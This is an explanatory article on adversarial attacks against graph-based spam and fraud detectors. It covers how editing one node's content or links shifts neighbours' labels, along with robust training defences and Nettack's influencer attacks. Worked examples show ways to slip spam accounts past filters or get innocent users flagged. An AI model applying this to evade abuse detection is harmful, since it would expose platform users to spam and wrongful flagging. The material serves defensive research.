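# Attacks that change one node's content to shift the labels of its neighbours in graph-based detectors

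## How a detector lets one item affect the verdict on another

Graph-based detectors label an item as spam, fake, fraudulent or malicious based on both its content and the items it is linked to, called its neighbours. Companies and researchers have built them for social network accounts, messages, product reviews, payments and domain names. Because links count as evidence, a change to one item can alter the label of another. For example, rewriting one post can change the detector's verdict on another post or account that nobody has edited. An attacker can use this to get a spam account past a filter by editing one of its neighbours, or to get an innocent account flagged.

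A graph-based detector represents a network as a graph, in which each item, such as an account, message, web page or domain name, is a node. An edge is a link between two nodes, such as a follow, a shared author or a shared address. A node's features are the numbers that represent its content, such as which words its posts contain, and its degree is the number of edges it has. A hop is one step along an edge, so a neighbour's neighbour is two hops away. In an attack, the target is the node whose label the attacker wants to change, and the edited node is the one whose content the attacker changes. These may be the same node, but attacks in which they differ are specific to graphs.

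### Why detectors use links

A single item often carries too little evidence. In *EGGS*, Brophy and Lowd (2020) built a spam filter for sites such as SoundCloud, Twitter and YouTube, where messages are so short that a classifier has little text to work with. Longer text does not always help. In *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014) cite work in which people who saw only the text of reviews did no better than chance at identifying fake ones, and suggest that readers could do better by also looking at the reviewers.

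Content is also the part that a spammer controls. Fakhraei, Foulds and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Spammer Detection in Evolving Multi-Relational Social Networks*, studied spammers on the social network Tagged.com who had already passed its first filters. Such spammers can pad their messages with random material or split one message into several, but they find it harder to control the pattern of their dealings with other users. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, give the same reason for the design of a detector that Facebook had by then run for more than two years. An account's owner decides how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send. The system computed more than 20,000 features per account by summarising the properties of connected items such as friends, shared devices and groups, usually out to two hops. Its designers estimated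 that it cut the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other methods caught. They left out the account's own properties because, in an experimental model, whether a user had posted a web link had come to outweigh everything else, and the model flagged almost everyone who posted one.

Neighbours are informative because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have the same label. Most spammers send more than one spam message, so a bad message makes the author's next one more suspect. Genuine users mostly befriend other genuine users and turn down many requests from fakes. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, measure homophily as the share of edges whose two ends have the same label:

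$$h = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\mathbb{1}[y_u = y_v]$$

Here $E$ is the set of edges, $y_u$ is the label of node $u$, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. A network in which 900 of 1,000 edges connect nodes with the same label has a ratio of 0.9.

The pattern has exceptions. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a large study of Renren, a Chinese social network, where fake accounts often sat inside real communities instead of forming their own cluster. The pattern also takes time to appear. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) note that tests of earlier graph methods often left out accounts younger than one to six months, because those accounts had not yet made most of their connections. Their own method for Facebook targeted accounts that were less than seven days old or had sent fewer than 50 friend requests. It instead used whom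 a new user sent requests to and who accepted.

Homophily is a property of true labels, but a detector has those for only some of the nodes. For the rest, it has features or labels guessed from features. When a spammer rewrites a post in innocuous words, the account is still a spammer's and is still linked to its neighbour, but the evidence passed along that edge changes.

### Two ways in which evidence travels

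Collective classification labels linked nodes jointly, so that each label depends on the others. In the simplest procedure, a classifier first predicts each node's label from that node's own features. A second pass predicts each label again from the node's features and a summary of its neighbours' predicted labels, such as the fraction that are spam. This step is repeated until the labels stop changing. One version of EGGS trains a separate classifier for each pass and adds features such as the share of the same user's messages that the previous classifier marked as spam. Brophy and Lowd found that one or two additional passes worked best.

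Other methods define a probability for every possible labelling of the whole network and look for a likely one:

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{v}\phi_v(y_v)\prod_{(u,v)\in E}\psi_{uv}(y_u,y_v)$$

The term $\phi_v$ is large when a label fits node $v$'s own evidence. The term $\psi_{uv}$ is large when the labels at the two ends of an edge are compatible, which under homophily means that they match. $Z$ only scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Editing one node's content changes only that node's $\phi$, but this can change which labelling of the whole network is most probable. Most programs approximate the best labelling, but when there are two classes and edges only reward agreement, an algorithm can find it exactly by cutting the graph in two.

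Edges can also represent abuse reports, as when Fakhraei and colleagues applied a model of this family to reports on Tagged.com. A report from a credible user raised the accused account's score, and a report against an evident spammer raised the reporter's credibility, so evidence passed in both directions along the same edge.

Message passing moves numbers instead of labels. Every node starts with its features as its representation, and in each round the detector updates that representation from those of the node's neighbours. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that classifies nodes in this way, with one layer for each round. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed, is a common simple kind. Its layer formula is

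$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-\frac12}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-\frac12}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

- $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the representations after $l$ layers. At the start, $H^{(0)}$ is $X$, the table of features.
- $\tilde{A} = A + I$, where the adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that its own representation counts too.
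- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links, including the link to itself.
- $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training. All nodes share it.
- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

For each node, the formula multiplies the representations of the node and its neighbours by fixed factors, adds them up and applies the learned weights to the sum. The factor for a neighbour $u$ of node $v$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of links, including its self-link. Kipf and Welling used two layers and turned the final output into a probability for each class. They trained the weights using only the errors on the few nodes with known labels.

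### A worked example

The effect of an edit is easier to follow with the learned weights stripped away. Suppose that a detector gives every post a spam score based on its text, then replaces that score with the mean of the post's own score and its neighbours' scores, and flags the post if the result is above zero. The target has a score of 0.5. It has two neighbours, A with 1.0 and B with 0.3. The mean is

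$$(0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6,$$

and the detector flags the target. Now the owner of A edits its post, and A's own score falls to −1.5. The mean becomes

$$(0.5 - 1.5 + 0.3)/3 \approx -0.23,$$

and the detector clears the target. Nobody has touched the target's text, which still scores 0.5 and would still get it flagged by a detector that ignored links.

If the target had eight neighbours like B instead of one, with A as the ninth neighbour, the mean before the edit would be 3.9/10, or 0.39. The same edit would lower it to 1.4/10, or 0.14, and the target would stay flagged. An edit to A moves the mean by the change in A's score divided by one more than the target's number of neighbours. To clear the target, A's score has to fall below −0.8 when the target has two neighbours, but below −2.9 when it has nine.

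Well-connected nodes were also harder to shift in experiments on trained networks. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran seven attacks against four undefended GNNs on three networks of scientific papers. The attacks changed the labels of targets with many connections in only 5% to 28% of cases, and targets with few connections were much more vulnerable. These attacks mostly altered edges, so the figures are only indirect evidence about content edits, but a smaller set of attacks on features showed largely the same trends. Xu and colleagues at Facebook made the same point about the averages they used, noting that a user can hardly change the mean age of all their friends' accounts, especially when there are many friends.

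Detectors use links because a new account has little content of its own. But a new account also has few links, so each neighbour strongly affects its score.

In the GCN, unlike in a plain average, the edited node's factor depends on how many edges that node has, which matters when choosing which node to edit. This is because the factor contains the degrees at both ends of the edge. If the target has two neighbours and A's only edge is the one to the target, A's factor is $1/\sqrt{3\times2}$, about 0.41. If A has 99 edges, its factor is $1/\sqrt{3\times100}$, about 0.06. In the plain average, it is one third in both cases.

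### How far an edit reaches

Take three nodes in a chain: the target, a middle node, and A. The target has no edge to A. In the first round of averaging, the middle node's score becomes the mean of three scores, and A supplies one third of it. The target's score becomes the mean of its own and the middle node's original score, so nothing from A has arrived yet. In the second round the target again averages two scores, and one of them is the middle node's new score. A's weight on the target is now

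$$\frac12\times\frac13 = \frac16.$$

The middle node, one hop closer, has a weight of 5/12. If A's score falls by 2.5, as in the earlier example, the target's score falls by about 0.42.

These weights are also the probabilities of a random walk. If a walker starts at the target and at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbour, all with equal probability, the chance of standing on A after two steps is also 1/6. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) proved that in a GCN with $k$ layers that uses the plain average, a node's relative influence on the target equals, in expectation, the probability that a $k$-step walk from the target ends at that node. They measured influence by how much a small change in the node's features alters the target's final representation. The proof assumes that every path through the network is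 equally likely to be active, which is not quite true of a trained model, but the influence patterns they plotted for trained GCNs looked much like those of the walks.

Distance can be a poor guide to how much weight a node has. The weights from separate routes add up, so if A reaches the target through two middle nodes instead of one, its weight after two rounds is 2/9, the same as each middle node's. Weight also depends on where the target is in the network. In the dense core of a social network, a short walk from the target can end almost anywhere, so no single node has much weight. At the thinly connected fringe, a walk of the same length can reach only a handful of nodes, so each has a sizeable share.

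Each round carries information only one hop, however, so $k$ rounds carry an edit's influence at most $k$ hops. In a GCN with two layers, rewriting the content of a node three hops from the target cannot change the target's score, because that content has zero weight. Two layers is a typical depth, since GCNs with more layers have tended to perform worse. The limit holds only if all nodes update at the same time and the detector's weights are already fixed. If the detector trains again on the altered data, the edit can change the weights that all nodes share and so affect nodes at any distance. Collective classification that runs until the labels settle also has no preset limit, so an edit there can in principle affect any node connected to it by a path.

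### Two harms

In the example, the edit cleared a post that deserved its flag. The same arithmetic can also get an innocent post flagged. Suppose an innocent target scores −0.4 and its neighbours score −0.6 and −0.2. The mean is −0.4, so the detector does not flag the target. If the owner of the first neighbour raises that post's score to 1.8, the mean becomes 0.4 and the detector flags the target.

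An attacker who wants to protect a spam account may well own both that account and its neighbour, and can then link them at will. To get a stranger flagged, the attacker first needs an edge to the stranger's account. The attacker can create this edge alone if it represents a follow or a mention, but the stranger has to accept a request if it represents friendship.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences, which Akoglu and colleagues warn are hard to estimate in advance. A missed spammer keeps spamming, while an honest customer flagged as a fraudster may leave. On a large platform, abusive accounts are rare among billions of users, so even a slight loss of precision means action against a great many legitimate people.

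### Kinds of attack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, separated the nodes that an attacker can alter from the node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. In a direct attack the attacker edits the target itself. In an influencer attack the attacker changes only other nodes, as in the worked example. Their illustration is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them so that the model misjudges another account, one outside the fraudster's control. They also gave the attacker a budget $\Delta$:

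$$\sum_u\sum_i |X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

$X$ and $A$ are the features and edges before the attack, and $X'$ and $A'$ are those after it. When every entry is 0 or 1, the left side counts the changed features and edges. Without a limit like this, the problem would be trivial because an attacker could rewrite the whole network.

An injection attack adds a new node with chosen content and links. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) represents this as extra rows in the feature table and extra rows and columns in the adjacency matrix, with the original entries unchanged. The attacker needs no control over any existing account, but in a simple average the new node has less effect than an edit of equal strength. In the earlier example, the target has neighbours A and B with scores of 1.0 and 0.3. Attaching a new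 node with a score of −1.5 brings the mean of the four scores to 0.075, and the target stays flagged. The edit to A had more effect because it replaced A's 1.0 with −1.5.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. Evasion changes the data after the model is trained, while poisoning changes the data it trains on. On graphs the two can overlap, as Zügner and colleagues point out, because many graph models train on the entire network, including the nodes whose labels they will later predict. Editing one of those nodes therefore changes the training data too, even if the attacker didn't intend it. Poisoning was only modestly more successful in tests by Ngo and colleagues. With a single change allowed, the best attack misled undefended models about 32% of the time through poisoning and 28% through evasion.

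The last distinction is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has access to the detector's internals and can calculate which change would move the target's score the most. A black-box attacker lacks this access and, as *JANUS* (2025) describes the setting, can usually only submit inputs and observe the results. Many attackers in the literature fall between the two. They cannot see the detector but have its training data, or similar data, and use it to build a surrogate model that imitates the detector. They then calculate the attack on the surrogate. How well the attack works on the real detector depends on how closely the surrogate resembles it. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, an attack that used a GCN as its surrogate did very well against other GCNs but lost much of its advantage against GNNs of a different design.

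## A spam-style classifier trained against edited content

EGGS, Brophy and Lowd's spam filter for short messages, first scores each message on its own using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability of spam. The features cover the text (length, links and 10,000 common text fragments) and the sender's past activity and position in the follower network. EGGS then revises these probabilities using related messages, such as those with the same sender or similar text.

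One version of EGGS trains a separate classifier for each pass. Suppose the first classifier marks three of a user's first four messages as spam. The second classifier then uses that share, 0.75, as evidence that the user's fifth message is spam. If the user rewrites one of the three so that the first classifier no longer marks it, the share falls to 0.5, and the fifth message looks less like spam to the second classifier although its text is the same. Brophy and Lowd computed these shares in order of posting, so an edit here affects only later messages.

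EGGS can also use a joint probability model, which carries evidence in both directions. The model connects all the messages in a group to an extra node, called a hub, which can also be spammy or not. A group of 100 messages then needs 100 edges instead of the 4,950 needed to connect every pair. Each edge multiplies the probability of a labelling by $1-\epsilon$ if the message and the hub agree and by $\epsilon$ if they differ, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a user has three messages with spam probabilities of 0.4, 0.85 and 0.85 based on their own features. The two suspicious messages raise the first message's probability to 0.78. If the user rewrites one of the suspicious messages so that its probability based on its own features drops to 0.1, the first message's probability falls to 0.35.

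An edit can also change the groups. EGGS groups messages with similar text, so rewriting one copy of a spam message can remove it from its group, and the remaining copies then lose the evidence it supplied.

Relations between messages helped most where the other features were weak. Brophy and Lowd measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 when a filter finds most of the spam with few false alarms. With all features, the best relational version raised the area from 0.460 to 0.604 on SoundCloud and from 0.539 to 0.617 on YouTube. On Twitter, the single-message classifier already reached 0.950, and relations added nothing. When they removed the text fragments, the single-message classifier scored only 0.466 on Twitter, and relations raised that to 0.630.

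They expected relations to be more useful against a spammer who rewrites messages, but they did not test an attack. *Collective Classification of Social Network Spam* (Brophy, 2017), a thesis on an earlier version of the filter, had ranked content features as the easiest for a spammer to manipulate and relational features as the hardest, but it did not test an attack either. The ranking is reasonable for a spammer who can disguise only one message. But a spammer who owns the related messages can change the relational features in EGGS by rewriting those messages, because the features summarise predictions that depend on text.

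### Scoring a whole network

*Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013), published seven years before EGGS, presents a method for training a joint classifier against edited content. A longer project report of the same title (Torkamani, 2013) contains the proofs and experiments.

Lowd (2016), in *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, explains the contest between spammers and filters using a filter that ignores links between emails. The filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" a weight of 1.5, and it blocks any email that scores above 1.0. An email with both words scores 2.5. The spammer adds "Eugene" and "Oregon", which have weights of −1.0 each, and the score drops to 0.5, so the email gets through. Retraining then raises the weights of the spam words and moves those of the harmless words closer to zero, and the same email scores 2.5 again. Earlier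 researchers who studied this contest assumed that each email stands alone, but Torkamani and Lowd dropped that assumption.

Their classifier is an associative Markov network, a joint model of the kind described earlier in which links can only reward agreement. It gives each possible labelling of the network a score:

$$h(w,x,y)=\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\,x_{ij}\,y_i^k+\sum_{(i,i')\in E}\sum_k w_e^k\,y_i^k\,y_{i'}^k$$

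Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if node $i$ contains word $j$, and $y_i^k$ is 1 if the labelling puts node $i$ in class $k$. The weight $w_j^k$ measures how strongly word $j$ indicates class $k$. The non-negative weight $w_e^k$ is added to the score for each linked pair whose nodes are both in class $k$. The classifier chooses the labelling with the highest score.

With two classes, finding the best labelling reduces to a minimum cut, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Checking every labelling would be infeasible, since even 100 nodes have about $10^{30}$ two-class labellings. In the simplest case, the reward for agreement is the same in both classes. The construction adds one extra node for "spam" and one for "legitimate", and connects every post to both. The capacity of each of these connections is the post's content score for that class, and the capacity of a link between two posts is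 the reward for agreement. A cut divides the posts between the two extra nodes. The total capacity of the connections that cross the divide equals the score that the corresponding labelling gives up, so the minimum cut gives the best labelling.

Suppose a target's text scores 1 for spam and 2 for legitimate, its neighbour's scores 4 for spam and 0 for legitimate, and giving both the same label adds 2 points. Labelling both as spam gives up only the target's 2 points for legitimate. Giving them different labels gives up at least 3 points, and labelling both as legitimate gives up 5, so the classifier flags both. The neighbour's owner then edits its text to score 1 for spam and 2 for legitimate. Labelling both as legitimate now gives up 2 points and labelling both as spam gives up 4, so the classifier clears both, even though the target's text has not changed.

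### Training against the worst edit

Ordinary training looks for weights under which the true labelling $\hat y$ beats every other labelling by a margin, and the margin is larger for labellings with more mistakes. Torkamani and Lowd added an adversary who can flip up to $D$ of the binary features, adding or removing words anywhere in the network. Training then solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\max_{x,\,y}\Big[h(w,x,y)-h(w,x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\Big]$$

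where $\Delta(y,\hat y)$ is the number of nodes that $y$ labels wrongly. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets how much training errors matter by comparison. The bracket measures how badly the true labelling falls short of its required margin over $y$. In ordinary training the features stay at their true values $\hat x$, and the maximum is over labellings alone. In the robust version it is also over every set of features that differs from $\hat x$ in at most $D$ places. The adversary therefore chooses the edits and the wrong labelling together, and can spend the whole budget where a few mistakes will spread to other nodes.

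To find the worst edit, Torkamani turned the maximum into a linear program, the problem of maximising a sum of weighted variables under linear limits. The score contains products of unknowns, such as $x_{ij}y_i^k$, which a linear program cannot include. Torkamani replaced each product with a new variable $z_{ij}^k$ that must not exceed either factor:

$$z_{ij}^k\le x_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}^k\le y_i^k$$

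Because the weights are non-negative, maximising the objective raises $z_{ij}^k$ to the smaller of the two factors, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1. The same method handles the products of two neighbours' labels. The program also allows features and labels to take fractional values between 0 and 1, which makes it quick to solve.

Training still contains a maximum inside a minimum. Every linear program that maximises has a twin, its dual, that minimises and has the same optimal value:

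$$\max_{v\ge0}\{c(w)^{\top}v: Av\le b\}=\min_{u\ge0}\{b^{\top}u: A^{\top}u\ge c(w)\}$$

Here $v$ represents the adversary's choices, $u$ contains the dual variables, and $A$ and $b$ express the limits on the adversary. The classifier's weights enter only through $c(w)$, which is linear in them. Replacing the maximum with its dual turns training into a single convex quadratic program that minimises over $w$ and $u$, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, and most of the problems in the experiments took less than a minute on one processor core.

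### The integrality theorem

A potential weakness of this method is that it allows fractional edits, while a real spammer cannot delete half a word. Torkamani states a theorem that, with two classes and no negative weights, the linear program has an optimal solution in whole numbers. If the theorem holds, the relaxed adversary is no stronger than a real one, and the quadratic program finds the best possible weights. The proof replaces the budget with a penalty for each edit and treats each feature as an extra node linked to the post that contains it. This turns the problem into an ordinary associative Markov network, which was already known to have whole-number solutions.

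The argument works when each edit carries a fixed penalty, but it can fail when there is a fixed limit on the number of edits. For example, suppose a single spam post contains two words, each with a weight of 1 as evidence of spam, and the adversary may make one edit. Doing nothing and keeping the true label gives the bracket a value of 0. Deleting one word and choosing the wrong label also gives 0, because the remaining word offsets the margin of 1. Deleting both words would give 1 but exceeds the limit. The linear program can half-delete both words and half-change the label, which uses exactly one edit and gives 0.5.

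The relaxed adversary can thus be stronger than any real one. Training still protects against every real edit within the budget, but the weights are not guaranteed to be optimal in general. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Torkamani reports that the solutions on one four-class dataset were always whole numbers, even though the theorem covers only two classes.

### How four classifiers fared under attack

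Torkamani tested the method on three kinds of data:

- Ten synthetic networks had 100 nodes each, with 30 possible words and two equally common classes. On average a node had eight neighbours, seven of them in its own class. Half of the nodes contained mostly neutral words, so a classifier needed links to label them.
- A network of political blogs from the 2004 US election had liberal and conservative labels. The features were 100 informative words from copies of the blogs collected in 2012.
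- News articles from Reuters had four topics and 200 words as features, with a link from each article to the two most similar ones.

The comparison covered four classifiers, one for each combination of using links or not and training against edits or not. Setting the robust relational classifier's edit budget to zero gives an ordinary associative Markov network. Setting its link weights to zero gives a robust classifier that ignores links, and doing both gives a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The simulated attacker knew each classifier's weights and could change between 0% and 25% of the features at test time. Finding the edits that cause the most errors is generally intractable, so the attacker solved the linear program instead.

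Under weak attacks, the ordinary relational classifier made fewer errors than the robust classifier that ignored links, but with larger attack budgets it made more. On the political blogs, the relational classifier's error jumped rather than rising steadily. Torkamani traced the jump to one or two of the eight test splits, in which so many nodes were mislabelled that their links led the classifier to mislabel their neighbours too. In those splits it did worse than the standard classifier, which ignored links and had no protection against edits. The same effect appeared more gradually in the synthetic and Reuters data.

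The synthetic networks show why there is a tipping point. A typical node has seven neighbours in its own class and one in the other. When all eight are labelled correctly, the links support the node's correct label by seven to one. If edits flip three of the seven, the links are tied at four each. One more flip gives the wrong label a majority of five to three, and the node's own label may then change too, giving each of its neighbours one more mislabelled neighbour. In a classifier without links, an edit affects only the node that contains it.

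The robust relational classifier had the lowest error at almost every attack strength. When Torkamani tuned it for an attacker who could change 20% of the features, its error on unattacked data rose by less than 1 percentage point on the synthetic and Reuters data. On the political blogs, its error fell slightly, perhaps because the blogs' vocabulary had changed between the collection dates and training against edits also helps with such changes.

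Random edits, even in large numbers, had little effect on any of the four classifiers. A test with random noise would therefore have missed the ordinary relational classifier's weakness, which appeared only when the attacker chose which words to change.

Part of the protection came from how the classifier spread its weights. Ordinary training put very high weights on a few words, so that adding or removing one of them moved a node's score a long way. Robust training kept the weights within a narrow range. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, later proved a more general connection between robustness and penalties on the weights, using a slightly different adversary. This adversary does not flip individual words but shifts the totals that the classifier compares between two labellings by a vector $\delta$. If the entries of $\delta$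 can add up to at most $B$ in size, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_1\le B} w^{\top}\delta = B\,\max_j |w_j|$$

because the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. Penalising the largest weight during training thus gives the same protection as simulating this adversary, without the simulation.

### What the tests left out

Web spam was a main motivation for the work, but none of its three datasets covered spam. Some of the old political blogs had turned into spam pages by 2012, and Torkamani removed them. Larger and more realistic problems such as web spam were left for future work. They often involve numeric features and few known labels, both of which would require changes to the method.

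The budget also covered the whole network, so the simulated attacker could edit honest nodes as freely as dishonest ones and concentrate all the changes in one area. A spammer who controls a handful of pages has much less choice. Torkamani notes that extra constraints could restrict the attacker to spam pages or give each page its own budget, but the experiments used neither. They also counted errors over all nodes, edited or not. The jump on the political blogs is good evidence that errors spread along links, but the results do not show how often an edit to one node changed the label of another.

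Edges stayed fixed throughout, even in the Reuters data, where they came from text similarity and rewriting a real article would therefore change its links. Torkamani did not let the adversary change edges because the mathematics requires every term to reward agreement. Unlike a word, which can favour one class, an edge only makes two labels more likely to match, so letting the adversary choose whether it is present would violate that requirement.

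This omission is serious for some detectors. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) points out that in bank fraud detection, an attacker can fake transactions, which are edges in the graph, more easily than change a feature such as a user's age. A spammer, however, can rewrite a post at will.

### Attacks on the links

In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) extended robust training to an attacker who adds and deletes edges. They gave each edge a variable that is 1 if the attacker keeps it and 0 otherwise. The reward for agreement then becomes a product of three unknowns, and the relaxed problem can have fractional solutions even with two classes. So their training method minimises an upper limit on the damage from the worst attack, and they proved a bound on how far this limit can be from the true optimum.

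Zhou and Vorobeychik tested their robust associative Markov network on news articles, web pages and two networks of scientific papers, each with roughly 850 to 1,200 nodes. After an attacker changed a small share of the edges, the ordinary version was less accurate than a classifier that ignored links. The robust version stayed more accurate than that classifier even when the attacker changed a relatively large share. Attacks on edges did more damage when the classifiers had fewer informative words, because they then relied more on links.

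Wang and Gong (2019) demonstrated such an attack on a large network in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*. They targeted a collective classifier that uses no content. It gives known fraudulent accounts a positive starting score, known legitimate accounts a negative one and all others zero. It then repeatedly sets each account's score to its starting score plus a fixed fraction of its neighbours' scores, and labels accounts that end below zero as legitimate. The attack searches for the set of link changes that requires the least effort to push chosen fraudulent accounts below zero.

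On a Twitter network of 21 million users, Wang and Gong chose 100 fraudulent accounts that the classifier had caught and allowed up to 20 link changes for each. Between 85% and 88% of them passed as legitimate when the attack treated every change as equally hard to make, compared with 1% to 2% after random changes. In tests on smaller networks, an attacker who knew only a fifth of the legitimate accounts and the links between them did almost as well as one who knew the whole network. On a Facebook network with simulated fraudsters, the attack also raised the share of legitimate accounts wrongly flagged from 1% to about 10%, although it was not designed to do this.

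Attacks on collective classifiers were less effective against graph neural networks. On the same Facebook network, the attack by Wang and Gong hid 94% of the chosen accounts from the collective classifier it was built for but 54% from a graph convolutional network (GCN). The attack that Zügner and colleagues designed for GCNs hid 64% from the GCN but only 22% from the collective classifier.

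## Nettack: misleading a graph neural network through the target's neighbours

Unlike Torkamani and Lowd's simulated attacker, Zügner and colleagues' Nettack can change only a short list of nodes. Before the tests, it was unclear whether links would help or hurt a graph neural network under attack. Averaging over many nodes might dilute an edit, or one edit might cause the network to mislabel many nodes at once.

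### The attacker's problem

Let $v$ be the target, $c_0$ its correct class and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of nodes that the attacker controls. The attacker looks for altered features $X'$ and edges $A'$ that solve

$$\max_{X',A'}\;\max_{c\neq c_0}\;\big(\ln Z^*_{vc}-\ln Z^*_{vc_0}\big)$$

where $Z^*_{vc}$ is the probability that the detector gives to class $c$ for the target after the attack. The bracket is negative as long as the correct class leads, and it turns positive once a wrong class overtakes it. The attacker can change words only at nodes in $\mathcal{A}$, and can change an edge only if at least one of its ends is in $\mathcal{A}$. All changes must fit within the budget $\Delta$. In a direct attack $\mathcal{A}=\{v\}$, and in an influencer attack $v\notin\mathcal{A}$.

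The detector trains on the altered network, so its weights $\theta^*$ also depend on what the attacker does:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;A',X')$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error on the nodes with known labels. The attacker would have to train a new graph neural network to score each candidate change exactly. Cora, one of the test graphs, has 1,433 possible words, so an attacker who controls five neighbours can choose among about 7,000 single-word changes and more than 25 million pairs of changes.

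### What one changed word does to another node

To avoid all this training, Zügner and colleagues planned the attack on a simpler surrogate. They took a GCN with two layers and removed the non-linear function between them. With $\hat A$ for the matrix of link factors $\tilde D^{-\frac12}\tilde A\tilde D^{-\frac12}$, the surrogate is

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $W$ is a single table with one weight for each word and class. They trained this table once, on the unaltered network. The lead of a wrong class $c$ over the correct class at the target is then a plain sum:

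$$L_c=\sum_u\sum_i[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,X_{ui}\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_0})$$

Each entry $X_{ui}$, which is 1 if node $u$ contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise, appears in exactly one term. Adding word $i$ to node $u$ therefore raises the lead by

$$[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_0}),$$

and deleting the word lowers it by the same amount.

The second factor measures how much more the word favours the wrong class than the correct one. It has the same value wherever the word appears. The first factor is the weight of node $u$ on the target after two rounds of message passing, and it is the same for every word. An attacker can therefore rank the words and the nodes separately. For two different nodes, the first factor is

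$$[\hat A^2]_{vu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}}\left(\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde d_v}+\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde d_u}+\sum_k\frac{a_{vk}a_{ku}}{\tilde d_k}\right)$$

where $a$ is 1 if two different nodes share an edge and 0 otherwise. The three terms correspond to three routes. The word's evidence can reach the target in the first round and stay there, stay at $u$ for one round and then move, or pass through a neighbour $k$ that both nodes share. At a node two hops away, only the last route exists.

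Suppose the target has two neighbours, A and B, and neither has any other edge. A's weight on the target is $(1/3+1/2)/\sqrt6$, about 0.34. The detector scores "spam" 0.6 above "legitimate" for the target, and a certain word favours "legitimate" over "spam" by 1.2. Adding the word to A's text cuts the target's 0.6 lead by 0.41, so two such words change its label to "legitimate". If A had 99 edges and still shared no neighbours with the target, its weight would be about 0.02, and the attacker would need 26 such words.

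The same formula helps to explain why direct attacks are stronger. In a network where every node has $d$ edges and linked nodes share no neighbours, a word has a weight of $1/(d+1)$ in the target's own text and $2/(d+1)^2$ in a neighbour's. Editing the target is therefore $(d+1)/2$ times as effective, or three times when each node has five edges and 50 times when each has 99. An influencer attack makes up for a little of this because the attacker can add the strongest word to several neighbours, but only once to the target.

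### Choosing the changes

Nettack finds the best permitted word change and the best permitted edge change, makes whichever moves the surrogate's score further, and repeats until it has used up the budget. The formula gives the exact effect of a word change on the surrogate. Edge changes are harder to evaluate because adding or removing an edge alters $\hat A^2$ itself, partly by changing the degrees of the nodes at both ends. Zügner and colleagues derived a quick way to update each affected entry without recomputing the whole matrix.

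This search does not look ahead, so it can miss two edge changes that work only together. If the attack changes only words, looking ahead would not improve the result for a given wrong class, because the effects of the changes add up.

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which estimates the effect of a tiny change to the input. But an edge in a graph is either present or absent, and Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient was often a poor estimate of the effect of adding or removing one, sometimes even having the wrong sign.

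Changing edges affected the surrogate more than changing words did. Combining the two worked best, and only about three changes were enough to mislead the surrogate about a typical target. Edges have more effect partly because a new edge brings all of another node's words closer to the target, while a word edit changes a single word.

### Keeping the new words plausible

A budget alone would let the attacker insert words that look absurd in context. Nettack therefore tests each new word against the words already in the text. The test uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words that have appeared together in at least one item. Let $S_u$ be the set of words originally in node $u$, let $d_j$ be the number of other words with which word $j$ has appeared, and let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add word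 $i$ only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}$$

The left side is the chance of ending up with word $i$ after picking a random word from the text and then a random companion of that word. The right side is half the highest value possible for any word. Deletions always pass because they create no new combinations.

Rare words count for more in this test than common ones. Suppose a text has three words that have appeared with 10, 20 and 500 other words. Each word's share is 1 divided by its count, which gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.002, and the threshold is half their total, or 0.076. A new word that has appeared with the first word passes, but one that has appeared only with the other two fails because their shares add up to 0.052.

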